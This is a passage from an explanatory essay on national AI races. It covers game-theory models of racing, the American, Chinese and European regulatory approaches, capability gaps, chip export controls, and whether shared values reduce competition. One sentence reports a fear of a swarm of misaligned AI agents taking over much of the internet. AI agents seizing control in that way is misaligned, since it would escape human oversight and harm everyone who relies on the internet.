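# National competition in AI and whether shared values make technology races less zero-sum

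## What is an AI race, and when is it zero-sum?

An AI race is a competition in which companies or governments speed up their AI work because each fears that another will get there first. The race between the United States and China gets the most attention, but American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also race each other. Many people think the United States and China are rivals because their values differ. One is a democracy and the other a one-party state, and each dislikes the world it expects the other to build. If this explanation is right, rivals who agreed about what a good world looks like would have less to race about, but it may be wrong or only partly right.

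A technology race differs from ordinary commercial competition because the competitors fear coming second. Two makers of washing machines compete on price and quality, but neither loses much if the other releases a new model three months earlier, and sometimes the later firm does better. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then researchers at OpenAI, describe the advantages of moving first and of moving later. A company that moves first can patent its work or keep it secret, make it hard for customers to leave, and hire scarce talent early. A company that moves later can build on the leader's research and enter a market whose customers and regulations it already understands. They acknowledge that AI may offer no first-mover advantage, in which case companies have much less reason to trade safety for speed.

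An arms race is a narrower kind of race, in which states build up weapons because other states are building up theirs. Part of AI competition is an arms race, but that part is hard to separate from the rest. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Nuclear weapons depend on facilities that outsiders can observe, they write, whereas military and civilian AI are often functionally identical.

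People also disagree about where the finish line is. Askell and colleagues distinguish a race to some endpoint from a perpetual race to stay ahead. The papers by Kreps and colleagues do not share a single definition of a race, and their editors cite an article that counts five races between the United States and China alone. In American discussions, the finish line is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as a person. But Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are aiming to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government offices, not to reach AGI. If Chan is right, an American victory on AGI would not necessarily mean that China had lost by its policymakers' own measure, though some Chinese companies are plainly trying to build the most advanced AI.

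### Zero-sum, positive-sum and mixed-motive contests

In a simple example, two sides, A and B, can each hold back or race. They compete only for shares of a fixed-size market, and if one side races while the other holds back, the racing side takes 2 points from the other. Each cell gives A's result first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 2 |
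| **A races** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

This contest is zero-sum. Whatever one side gains, the other loses, so the payoffs in each cell add up to zero. No agreement could leave both A and B better off, so they have nothing to negotiate about.

Now suppose each side chooses whether to publish a discovery about treating cancer. A discovery helps nobody until the side that made it publishes it, and then it gives each side 2 points.

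| | B publishes | B keeps it secret |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes** | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| **A keeps it secret** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

A contest is positive-sum when the total can grow and both sides can come out ahead. Here B's gain costs A nothing.

Most real contests mix the two. Take the first table again and add one thing: if anybody races, hurried work makes an accident more likely, and that risk costs both sides 1 point. (To keep the arithmetic simple, a second racer adds no further danger.)

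| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, −3 | −1, −1 |

This contest is mixed-motive, meaning that the sides' interests are partly opposed and partly shared. A would still like to beat B, but both prefer the top left cell to the bottom right one, so an agreement could leave both better off.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each side, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. It is a prediction of what self-interested players will settle on, and the outcome can be bad for everyone. In the last table, the only equilibrium is for both sides to race.

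That table is also a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B holds back (1 against 0) or races (−1 against −3), and the same is true for B. So both race and finish at −1, though both would have got 0 by holding back. A promise to hold back does not help by itself, because each side gains by defecting, that is, by breaking or declining to join a cooperative arrangement to get an advantage.

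If the harm from the accident risk rises from 1 to 3, a side that races alone gets 2 − 3 = −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get from mutual restraint. But if B races, A should still race, since −3 is better than −5. There are now two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Both sides do best by cooperating, but each will cooperate only if it is confident that the other will. The game changes in this way once the shared harm exceeds 2, the advantage of racing alone, even if A and B don't change their views of each other's values.

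In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to feel safer make the other feel less safe, even if neither means any harm. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian, describes what may be an example. People in Washington told Qian that tighter controls on chip exports would put the United States further ahead and so make it more comfortable with slowing down. When asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. But each month the United States adds to its lead to feel comfortable puts China a month further behind. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a government might attack a rival's AI projects because it fears an AI-enabled first strike, even if such a strike is not technically feasible.

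The dispute over which of these games describes AI is about the payoffs in the tables. Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation between developers more likely: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a side that cooperates alone (the −3), small gains from exploiting a cooperative rival (the 1), and large shared losses if nobody cooperates (the −1). Most of these factors correspond to payoffs in the tables. Shared values are not on the list, but they might encourage cooperation through several of the five factors.

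### What the contestants are competing for

Standing is wholly rival because only one country or company can be first. Market share is rival too, but the market is growing, so two companies can both sell more while one of them loses share. Military advantage is also rival, since it is by definition an advantage over someone else. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports Donald Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins", which treats the whole contest as zero-sum. But James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI would not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, so even a country with an enormous lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. If Fearon is right, winning would bring a real military advantage, but a much smaller one than Trump's view implies.

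Other stakes are not rival, and both sides can have a shared interest in them whatever their values. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A drug developed in one country would also work in another, though patents and prices may keep it from patients in either. Avoiding a shared disaster is the clearest example. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet, and Fearon fears that small groups will use AI to make biological weapons. Both dangers would cross borders. Chinese officials also warn of threats from AI to security and governance, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

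A single AI release can be zero-sum between two sellers, a gain for buyers, and a new risk for both sellers' countries. In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2, a model that cost less than a tenth as much to run as Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. When a customer switches from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2, Anthropic loses the business to Z.ai, but the customer, which may well be an American firm, saves money. Z.ai also published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download and run it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that on 70 narrow hacking tasks GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. Criminals can use that skill against Chinese victims as easily as American ones.

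### The contestants in late 2026

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a changing group of dozens in China. The American companies mostly keep their models' weights private. The Chinese group includes large technology companies (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance) and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Most of them release their best models as open weights, which makes the models popular but hard to earn money from. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the combined income of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic take in. The leading American companies also have about 16 times as much computing power.

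China's best AI models are about half a year behind America's. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that between 2023 and the end of 2025 every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours put it at six and a half months in December 2026. That may be too low, because such comparisons use release dates, and American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead for this reason. It also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not closely follow American ones, for example by training on the outputs of American models.

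Some estimates of the gap are shorter. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which need not be Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a similar figure, 4.4 months, from Mozilla, a nonprofit that campaigns for open models. But the measured gap depends heavily on whether developers can see the test questions in advance. Hindustan Times cites an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, that put Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten behind on private ones. The US government's testing centre also used private tests to evaluate DeepSeek's V4 model, and The Decoder reports that the centre rated V4 level with an American model eight months older.

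Estimates of the gap in hacking ability, which matters most to security officials, differ. AISI found two Chinese models four and five months behind, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured for open models in 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, estimates that a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind.

Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported a difference of 2.7% in April, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%, calling it the lowest on record. These percentages compare test scores, and a small difference can still mean a lag of half a year. A single release can also change perceptions of the gap. In July, Axios published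 *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) about Moonshot's Kimi K3, which one ranking had placed third in the world. By mid-September, newer American models had pushed it down to ninth, according to The Korea Times.

Most countries use American or Chinese models and build nothing comparable, so they can lose access because of decisions made abroad. In June 2026, the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching the model off for everyone, according to Hindustan Times. Kumari warns that countries outside the contest could also lose influence over the rules for AI. Turobov (2026) is more hopeful in *Beyond the AI arms race*. Turobov's project analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies as different as NATO and the African Union, and found that they were arriving at similar priorities, including accountability, data protection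 and the use of AI in health. They did so because they faced similar problems, not by negotiating with each other. What governments write in policy documents is weaker evidence than what they are willing to give up, but the finding suggests that they can agree on practical aims even when they disagree about political systems.

### Two claims to test

The belief that values drive the race contains two claims. One is that rivals with different values race harder than otherwise similar rivals who share values. The other is that rivals can hold back only if they share values. "Shared values" here means agreement on what outcomes are good. This is more than a shared interest, since two governments that agree on almost nothing may both want to avoid an engineered plague.

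Amodei's plan for slowing down would have AI companies in democratic countries coordinate first on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, but only "to the extent this is possible". That order makes sense if cooperation depends on values. It makes just as much sense if the main obstacle is verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement, which Amodei also mentions. Companies under one legal system are easier to inspect than a foreign rival, regardless of their values.

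The two claims also need different evidence. Showing that different values make rivals race harder requires comparing a race between friends with a race between enemies for much the same prize, and such pairs of races are rare. One clear case of ideological enemies limiting a dangerous technology would be enough to refute the claim that restraint requires shared values, though the weaker claim that shared values make restraint easier could still be true.

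## How do the American, Chinese and European approaches to AI differ?

A national AI development model is the way a country funds, steers, regulates and spreads AI. The best-known classification comes from *Digital Empires* (2023), a book about digital technology in general by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. Bradford calls the American model market-driven, the Chinese one state-driven and the European one rights-driven. American governments mostly leave companies alone and trust competition and free speech to produce good results. The Chinese state uses technology to grow the economy and keep the Communist Party in control. European governments step in to protect people's rights and limit the power of large companies.

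If these labels are accurate, the three disagree about what technology is for, and that is a disagreement about values.

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | Mostly private companies | Private companies, with help from central and local government | Private companies on a smaller scale, with public money for computing |
| **Who decides** | Companies, while Washington and the states dispute who may regulate them | The Party and central ministries set aims for companies and local governments | EU institutions write the law, which national and EU bodies enforce |
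| **What the law requires of models** | No federal licence; voluntary testing; some state laws | Registration, testing and political limits for public chatbots | Duties that grow with the risk, and a few bans |
| **How companies release models** | Mostly closed | Mostly open weights | Both, but few companies are near the frontier |
| **What the government says AI is for** | Global dominance, prosperity, security | Growth, social stability, international standing | Safe AI that respects rights, and competitiveness |

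### Money and authority

Private companies build the leading models in the United States, China and Europe. The Trump administration makes private-sector leadership a principle in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The plan promises to remove regulations that slow companies down and proposes limiting some federal funding for states with burdensome AI laws (full text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

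The Chinese state is more involved, but private companies also fund AI. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba alone promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years. That is more than six times the 60 billion yuan in the national AI fund that China had set up a month earlier, though local governments also subsidise companies and computing centres. The European Commission announced a plan in 2025 to raise €200 billion for AI and expected private investors to provide €150 billion of it.

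The bigger difference is who sets the direction. In August 2025, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its AI Plus policy, instructing ministries and local governments to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government itself. No American official could issue such an instruction to the whole economy. The policy set targets for the use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These figures are hard to measure, but they give thousands of local officials a goal.

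Americans have not settled who may regulate AI. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC argues that the president has no power to override state laws. Congress has that power but has not used it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, is now rewriting the leading federal bill so that states could keep stricter laws.

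### What the law requires of models

An American developer needs no federal permission to release a model. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that rules out compulsory licensing. Under the order, developers can choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before they share them with other partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking for the order to cover.

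In September, six AI companies signed a one-page accord at the White House, promising internal controls, outside audits and an independent committee. Trump called this "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies have since promised to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and want the committee to meet by the end of January, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) on the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

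China regulates the content that AI models produce. Under interim rules from July 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not let their models produce material that incites people to overthrow the state. The same article also requires companies to prevent discrimination and respect privacy, requirements similar to those in European law. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment before launch.

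Guidance issued in 2024 by China's cybersecurity standards committee turns these principles into a test. A company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a third set that it should answer, so a company can't pass by building a chatbot that avoids politics altogether. The interim rules do not cover models that a company uses only for its own research.

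The EU's AI Act imposes more duties on riskier AI. It bans a few uses and puts heavy obligations on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks, its developer must also test for those risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

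But the EU amended the Act in June 2026, before the high-risk rules took effect. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2027 to comply, and systems inside regulated products have until August 2028, as Pala (2026) reports in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*. The amendments also ban systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, and they put the EU's AI Office in charge of enforcement for some general-purpose AI, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has delayed the rules without fixing the law.

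### How companies release models, and what governments want from them

Chinese companies give their best models away while American companies keep theirs private, which is odd on Bradford's classification, given China's strict censorship and America's free speech. Commercial position explains this better than values do. Anthropic and OpenAI can charge for access because they are ahead. A Chinese company that is half a year behind and short of chips to serve customers can still win users by letting them run the model on their own computers. The American government would like more open models too. Officials write in the AGORA text that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, and that America needs leading ones "founded on American values".

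The three governments describe their aims very differently. In the *Action Plan*, the Trump administration calls AI a race for "global dominance" and proposes exporting American systems to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The White House page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* adds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards.

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan a few days after the American plan. The Chinese plan is less specific, according to Emmie Hine, a researcher at Yale, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*. In it, the Chinese government calls for rules made through the United Nations and for help to developing countries. Hine thinks this language is probably part sincere and part diplomacy. It also suits China's position, since a country that is behind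 and under export controls gains more from international sharing than the leader does. The United States, as the leader, has the opposite interest. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that might constrain innovation, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*.

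Even the European Commission, which emphasises risks, says on its *AI Act* page that the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally." So the United States, China and the EU all want to lead, though the EU hopes to lead mainly in regulation.

### Cases that don't fit the labels

The American government intervenes a great deal in the AI market, although Bradford calls its approach market-driven. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from using Fable 5. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the company's directors to reinstate him, and they did.

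The American government also tries to influence the content of model outputs. Under the Action Plan, federal agencies are to buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias", and officials are to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal guide to AI risk. China's system is much stricter. A Chinese company that breaks the content rules can lose the right to offer its chatbot to the public, while an American company that ignores the procurement rule loses government contracts.

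China fits its label better, but not perfectly. In *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race* (2024), Shen and Kessler describe a regulatory crackdown from 2020 that cut the value of Chinese technology companies by $1.1 trillion, an unusually clear case of a state putting control ahead of profit. But the government did not plan DeepSeek's success, and the companies behind China's best models compete fiercely with each other. Hine notes that China has also regulated deepfakes and facial recognition. Such rules can protect individuals against companies, though much less against the state.

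The EU postponed protections for individuals after companies and member states complained that nobody was ready, and the AI Act does not apply to military AI. But EU legislators kept a safeguard that the Commission wanted to drop. Companies that decide for themselves that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk must still register it, according to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*.

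Bradford's labels are a fair guide to what each government does when little is at stake for its power or its economy, but a poor one when governments fear falling behind, which is when a race is most likely. Regulation also reveals little about values. Americans and Europeans mostly agree on elections, free speech and independent courts, yet their AI laws differ from each other about as much as either differs from China's.

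### How far apart are the values?

The American, Chinese and European approaches are similar in their stated principles. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard compared 36 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and other groups, including Chinese ones. Every document mentioned fairness, and nearly all mentioned privacy and accountability. But these principles are easy to endorse, and two governments can mean different things by them. China's political system, for example, is compatible with privacy from companies but not with privacy from the police.

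Shen and Kessler, writing for the Washington think tank Third Way, see a much wider gap. They list six contrasts, including free speech against social harmony and individual privacy against deference to authority. They also point out that both governments fear AI will cause unrest, but Chinese officials worry that chatbots will give people information that is too real, while Americans worry that it will be too fake. They wrote to advise Americans on how to win, so they had reason to look for differences, but the difference over political speech is real and is explicit in Chinese law.

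Opinion surveys also show large gaps, though not always in values. In 2024 Ipsos, a polling company, asked 23,685 adults in 32 countries whether AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. This is a difference in optimism, and people whose living standards have risen with every new technology may be more optimistic about the next one without having different values. Ipsos surveys people online, so its Chinese respondents are probably more urban and better educated than the country as a whole.

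Shen and Kessler cite a 2022 survey by Edelman, a public relations firm, in which 91% of Chinese respondents said they trusted their government, compared with 37% of Americans. People in China have good reason to be careful when answering such questions. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) estimated that direct questions overstate support for the Chinese regime by about 25 percentage points. They used a list experiment, in which people say only how many statements on a list they agree with, not which ones. If the Edelman survey overstated trust by as much, about two thirds of Chinese respondents would still trust their government, far more than in the United States.

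The evidence that Chinese and American attitudes to privacy differ is weaker than it looks. In one survey that Shen and Kessler cite, only 19% of Chinese consumers were unwilling to give personal information in return for good personalised services. In another, over 90% of Americans thought it important to control who has their data. But the surveys were seven years apart and asked different questions. Many people would both want that control and give up data for a good service, as they do when they use Google Maps.

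To compare the values that models express, Buyl and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, asked American, Chinese and other models to describe thousands of political figures, then asked each model to rate how favourable its own descriptions were. Western models described people who championed liberal values such as human rights more favourably, while Chinese models favoured people who supported a strong state. But American models also differed from each other, and the same model gave different assessments in English and in Chinese, so part of the gap comes from the text in each language rather than from the developer's intentions.

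Following a recommendation in the Action Plan, the American government's testing centre evaluated DeepSeek's models. It found in September 2025 that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. The centre, which belongs to a rival government, chose the questions and did not run the same test for American narratives. Even so, the result is unsurprising, because Chinese law requires companies to train their public chatbots to behave in roughly this way.

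The Chinese and American governments are furthest apart on political rights, especially whether citizens may criticise and replace their rulers. They are much closer on what they want from AI, such as higher incomes, cures for diseases and no disasters. The political disagreement matters more in a race if people expect the winner to impose its political system on the loser.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

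Many Americans assume that China is trying to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take up this argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They write that China's government does not publicly talk or act as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and that they do not see the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons programmes. They think some Americans who tell the story believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit when politicians fear that regulation will let China win.

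In May 2026, the White House invited technology executives to watch Trump sign an earlier version of the June order on model testing. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied against it overnight, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), and Trump cancelled the ceremony. Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) quotes the public explanation that America was leading China and Trump did not want to "get in the way of that lead". The tests in the cancelled order were already voluntary, so it is hard to see how they could have ended America's lead. Trump signed a nearly identical order less than two weeks later.

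There is evidence that some people in China are racing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said for years that the company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. The city of Beijing published measures to promote AGI in 2023, and the national AI plan of 2017 aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China's low spending on computing is weak evidence that it is not racing, because American export controls stop its companies from buying as many advanced chips as they want. The lack of a known secret programme is also weak evidence, because outsiders would not know about one that was well hidden.

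The evidence fits what Chan told Congress about the Chinese government's priorities. Some Chinese companies do want to build superintelligence, as several American companies do, but the public record contains no sign of a Chinese state programme to reach it first. (American official language is no longer a reliable guide to American aims, since an order of September 2026 tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind.)

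If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China is not racing, and America races anyway, China may start racing in response, as Rendall and colleagues warn. This would be a security dilemma, which can arise without any conflict of values. If he is wrong and America relaxes, it could lose its lead before it notices. The argument that democracies must win the race depends partly on which of these errors is worse.

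### How far have the two systems separated?

Chip controls are the most deliberate attempt to separate the two systems. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips, most of which Nvidia designs. But in July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, as part of a deal in which China eased limits on its exports of rare earths. China processes about 90% of these minerals and Nvidia has about 92% of the market for graphics chips, according to Hine, so each country can hurt the other's AI industry.

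In December 2025 the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, according to records that Lau and colleagues describe. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Rendall and colleagues take the decision to allow H200 sales as a sign that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. If the government believed Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins everything, it would be unlikely to offer its rival hundreds of thousands of chips.

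Chinese companies also got around the controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries, which could buy the restricted chips legally. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Members of Congress want to go further. The latest version of one bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The American and Chinese industries still seem closely connected, since Washington needed the interim rule four years after the first controls.

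Research ties offer another measure. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) covers almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. Countries that publish more collaborate more with everyone, so a raw count of joint papers is not enough to measure the tie between two countries. In 2021, for example, Italians wrote 198 AI papers with French colleagues, about 5% of Italy's international collaborations. Tunisians wrote only 52 with French colleagues, but these were about 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations.

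Gallo and colleagues compared the real network of joint papers between countries with randomised ones, in which each country kept roughly the same number of partners and joint papers but its partners were chosen by chance. They called a tie significant if the real number of joint papers was more than two standard deviations above the random average. Between 2017 and 2021 the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but they had none with each other. American and Chinese researchers wrote more papers together each decade, but the total fell further and further below the number expected by chance. They also cited each other less than expected.

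The shortfall in joint papers between America and China may not mean that the world is splitting into two camps. It began growing in the 2000s, long before chip controls or talk of a race to AGI, and most of the countries that publish the most AI research are drifting apart from one another by the same measure. Britain, France, Germany and Italy have significant ties with neighbours that publish less but not with each other, though they aren't enemies. Some of the distance between America and China may therefore come from factors that separate large research systems in general, such as having enough good colleagues at home. The data on joint papers also end in 2021, so they can't show the effects of later controls.

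Other countries have not aligned with the United States or China according to their political systems. Britain and Germany have moved towards the United States and away from China, while France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel have grown closer to both. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan have moved towards China and away from the United States. Poland and South Korea are democracies and American allies. Taiwan is a democracy that China threatens to take by force, so if shared political values decided who works with whom, its researchers should have moved towards the United States and away from China.

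## When would shared values make rivals compete less?

When politicians say that two countries share values, they often mean that the countries have a common enemy or have long worked together. Five things are easy to confuse here, and each can exist without the others.

| What the two sides share | What it means | A case without the other four |
|---|---|---|
| **Values** | They agree on what outcomes are good | Two malaria charities that have never heard of each other apply for the same grant |
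| **An interest** | Both want to reach or avoid some outcome | A smuggler and the customs officer who has just arrested him are in the same sinking boat |
| **An identity** | Both see themselves as members of one group | Communists and Nationalists fight the Chinese civil war of the late 1940s, each claiming to be the true China |
| **A norm** | Each expects the other to follow a rule | Strangers play poker in a casino |
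| **Trust** | Each leaves itself open to harm because it believes the other will not take advantage | Neighbours who quarrel about politics and religion keep each other's spare keys |

Charities that all want malaria to end still have opposed interests when they compete for the same grant. Poker players can do without trust when the casino films the table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trusting someone involves accepting some risk that they will let you down, and monitoring them can reduce that risk. A government that checks everything its rival does is relying more on its inspectors than on its rival.

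The United States and Britain have all five to some degree, so it is impossible to tell from their good relations which one matters. The difference has practical consequences because two governments can negotiate a norm or set up inspections within a few years, but neither can expect to change the other's values on purpose.

### Wanting the same thing for yourself

In the 1520s Francis I of France and the Holy Roman Emperor Charles V went to war over Milan. Immanuel Kant joked about their quarrel in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), quoting a pledge by Francis, "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also", when both wished for Milan. Kant was arguing against philosophers who thought the desire for happiness could serve as a universal moral law because everyone has it. He replied that each person wants their own happiness, so if everyone made that desire their rule, the result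 would be the "extreme opposite of harmony".

Philosophers call a value agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same aim, such as ending malaria. A value is agent-relative if the aim refers to whoever holds it, such as *my* children doing well or *my* country coming first. Two people who share an agent-neutral value should each be glad when the other succeeds, but sharing an agent-relative value may make them rivals.

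Francis and Charles agreed about a great deal. Both were Catholic monarchs, and in 1530 Francis married Charles's sister. They still went to war again, and in 1536 Francis allied with the Ottoman sultan Suleiman, a Muslim who shared little with him except a wish to weaken Charles.

The American and Chinese governments are in the same position as the two kings. Both want their own country to lead in AI, and this shared value is part of why they are rivals. Persuading the Chinese government to care about leading as much as the American one does would make the race worse.

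One test of which kind of value a government holds is how its officials would react if an ally won. An American official who only wants AI to respect free speech should be content if a Canadian company builds the best models, but one who wants America to be first should not be. Most officials probably want both, so it also matters how much of the benefit they see in winning depends on each.

### How much of the race would agreement remove?

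*Linking Conflict to Inequality and Polarization* (Esteban and Ray, 2011) models a contest over a prize of this mixed kind. Groups within a country, such as ethnic groups, compete to control the national budget. The winners can keep part of it for themselves and must spend the rest on public goods for everyone. They choose which public goods to fund, so they might pick schools that teach in their own language. Each group puts resources into the contest, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total resources all groups put in.

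Esteban and Ray define the distance between two groups as how much worse off a member of one group would be with the other group's preferred public goods than with their own group's. When values converge, this distance shrinks, and so does the public part of the stakes. The private part stays the same, because groups that agree about schools can still want the same money.

In a race between countries, the private prize is the part that only the winner can enjoy, such as profit, rank or military advantage. The ideological stake is the part that comes from the world being run by your values and not the rival's. A simplified version of the contest shows how the two combine. Suppose two equal sides compete for a prize worth V. Side A spends x and side B spends y, so A wins with probability x/(x + y), and A's expected profit is

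V · x/(x + y) − x.

A should keep spending until one more unit adds only one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when V · y/(x + y)² = 1. Since the sides are equal, they spend the same amount, and putting x = y into the equation gives x = V/4.

If the private prize is worth 60 and the ideological stake 40, then V is 100 and each side spends 25. If the two sides come to agree completely on values, the ideological stake disappears, V falls to 60, and each side spends 15. Spending falls by 40%, but the race continues because each side still wants the private prize.

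How much full agreement would reduce spending depends heavily on how the prize divides, and 60 and 40 are invented numbers. With a private prize of 10 and an ideological stake of 90, full agreement would cut each side's spending from 25 to 2.5. With a private prize of 90 and an ideological stake of 10, it would cut spending only to 22.5. Nobody has measured the split for AI. Sharing a value can also increase spending if the value is agent-relative, such as each government wanting to be first itself. If both governments come to care more about being first, and this adds 20 to the private prize, V rises from 100 to 120 and each side spends 30.

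The example also somewhat overstates the fall from 25 to 15, because it assumes that every unit of effort costs the same. Esteban and Ray assume that each extra unit costs more than the last, as it does when companies compete for a limited number of good researchers. If the cost rises with the square of effort, removing 40% of the prize reduces effort by only 23%.

Esteban and Ray assume that the groups are already in conflict, though they note that the losses from open conflict may deter groups from starting one. So their model helps explain how hard rivals race, but is much less useful for judging whether rivals could agree not to race. The contest in their model wastes money but endangers no one, and models in which racing lowers safety can give different answers.

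Private and ideological prizes are not fully separate, because a country's view of its rival can change what the private prize is worth. Military advantage over a country you do not fear isn't worth much. In the early 1920s, Britain planned the size of its air force with France's in mind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, notes that after Hitler's rise, each country felt safer when the other built more arms. Both were democracies in both periods, but they had a common enemy only in the second, which gave them a shared interest.

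### The fear of holding back alone

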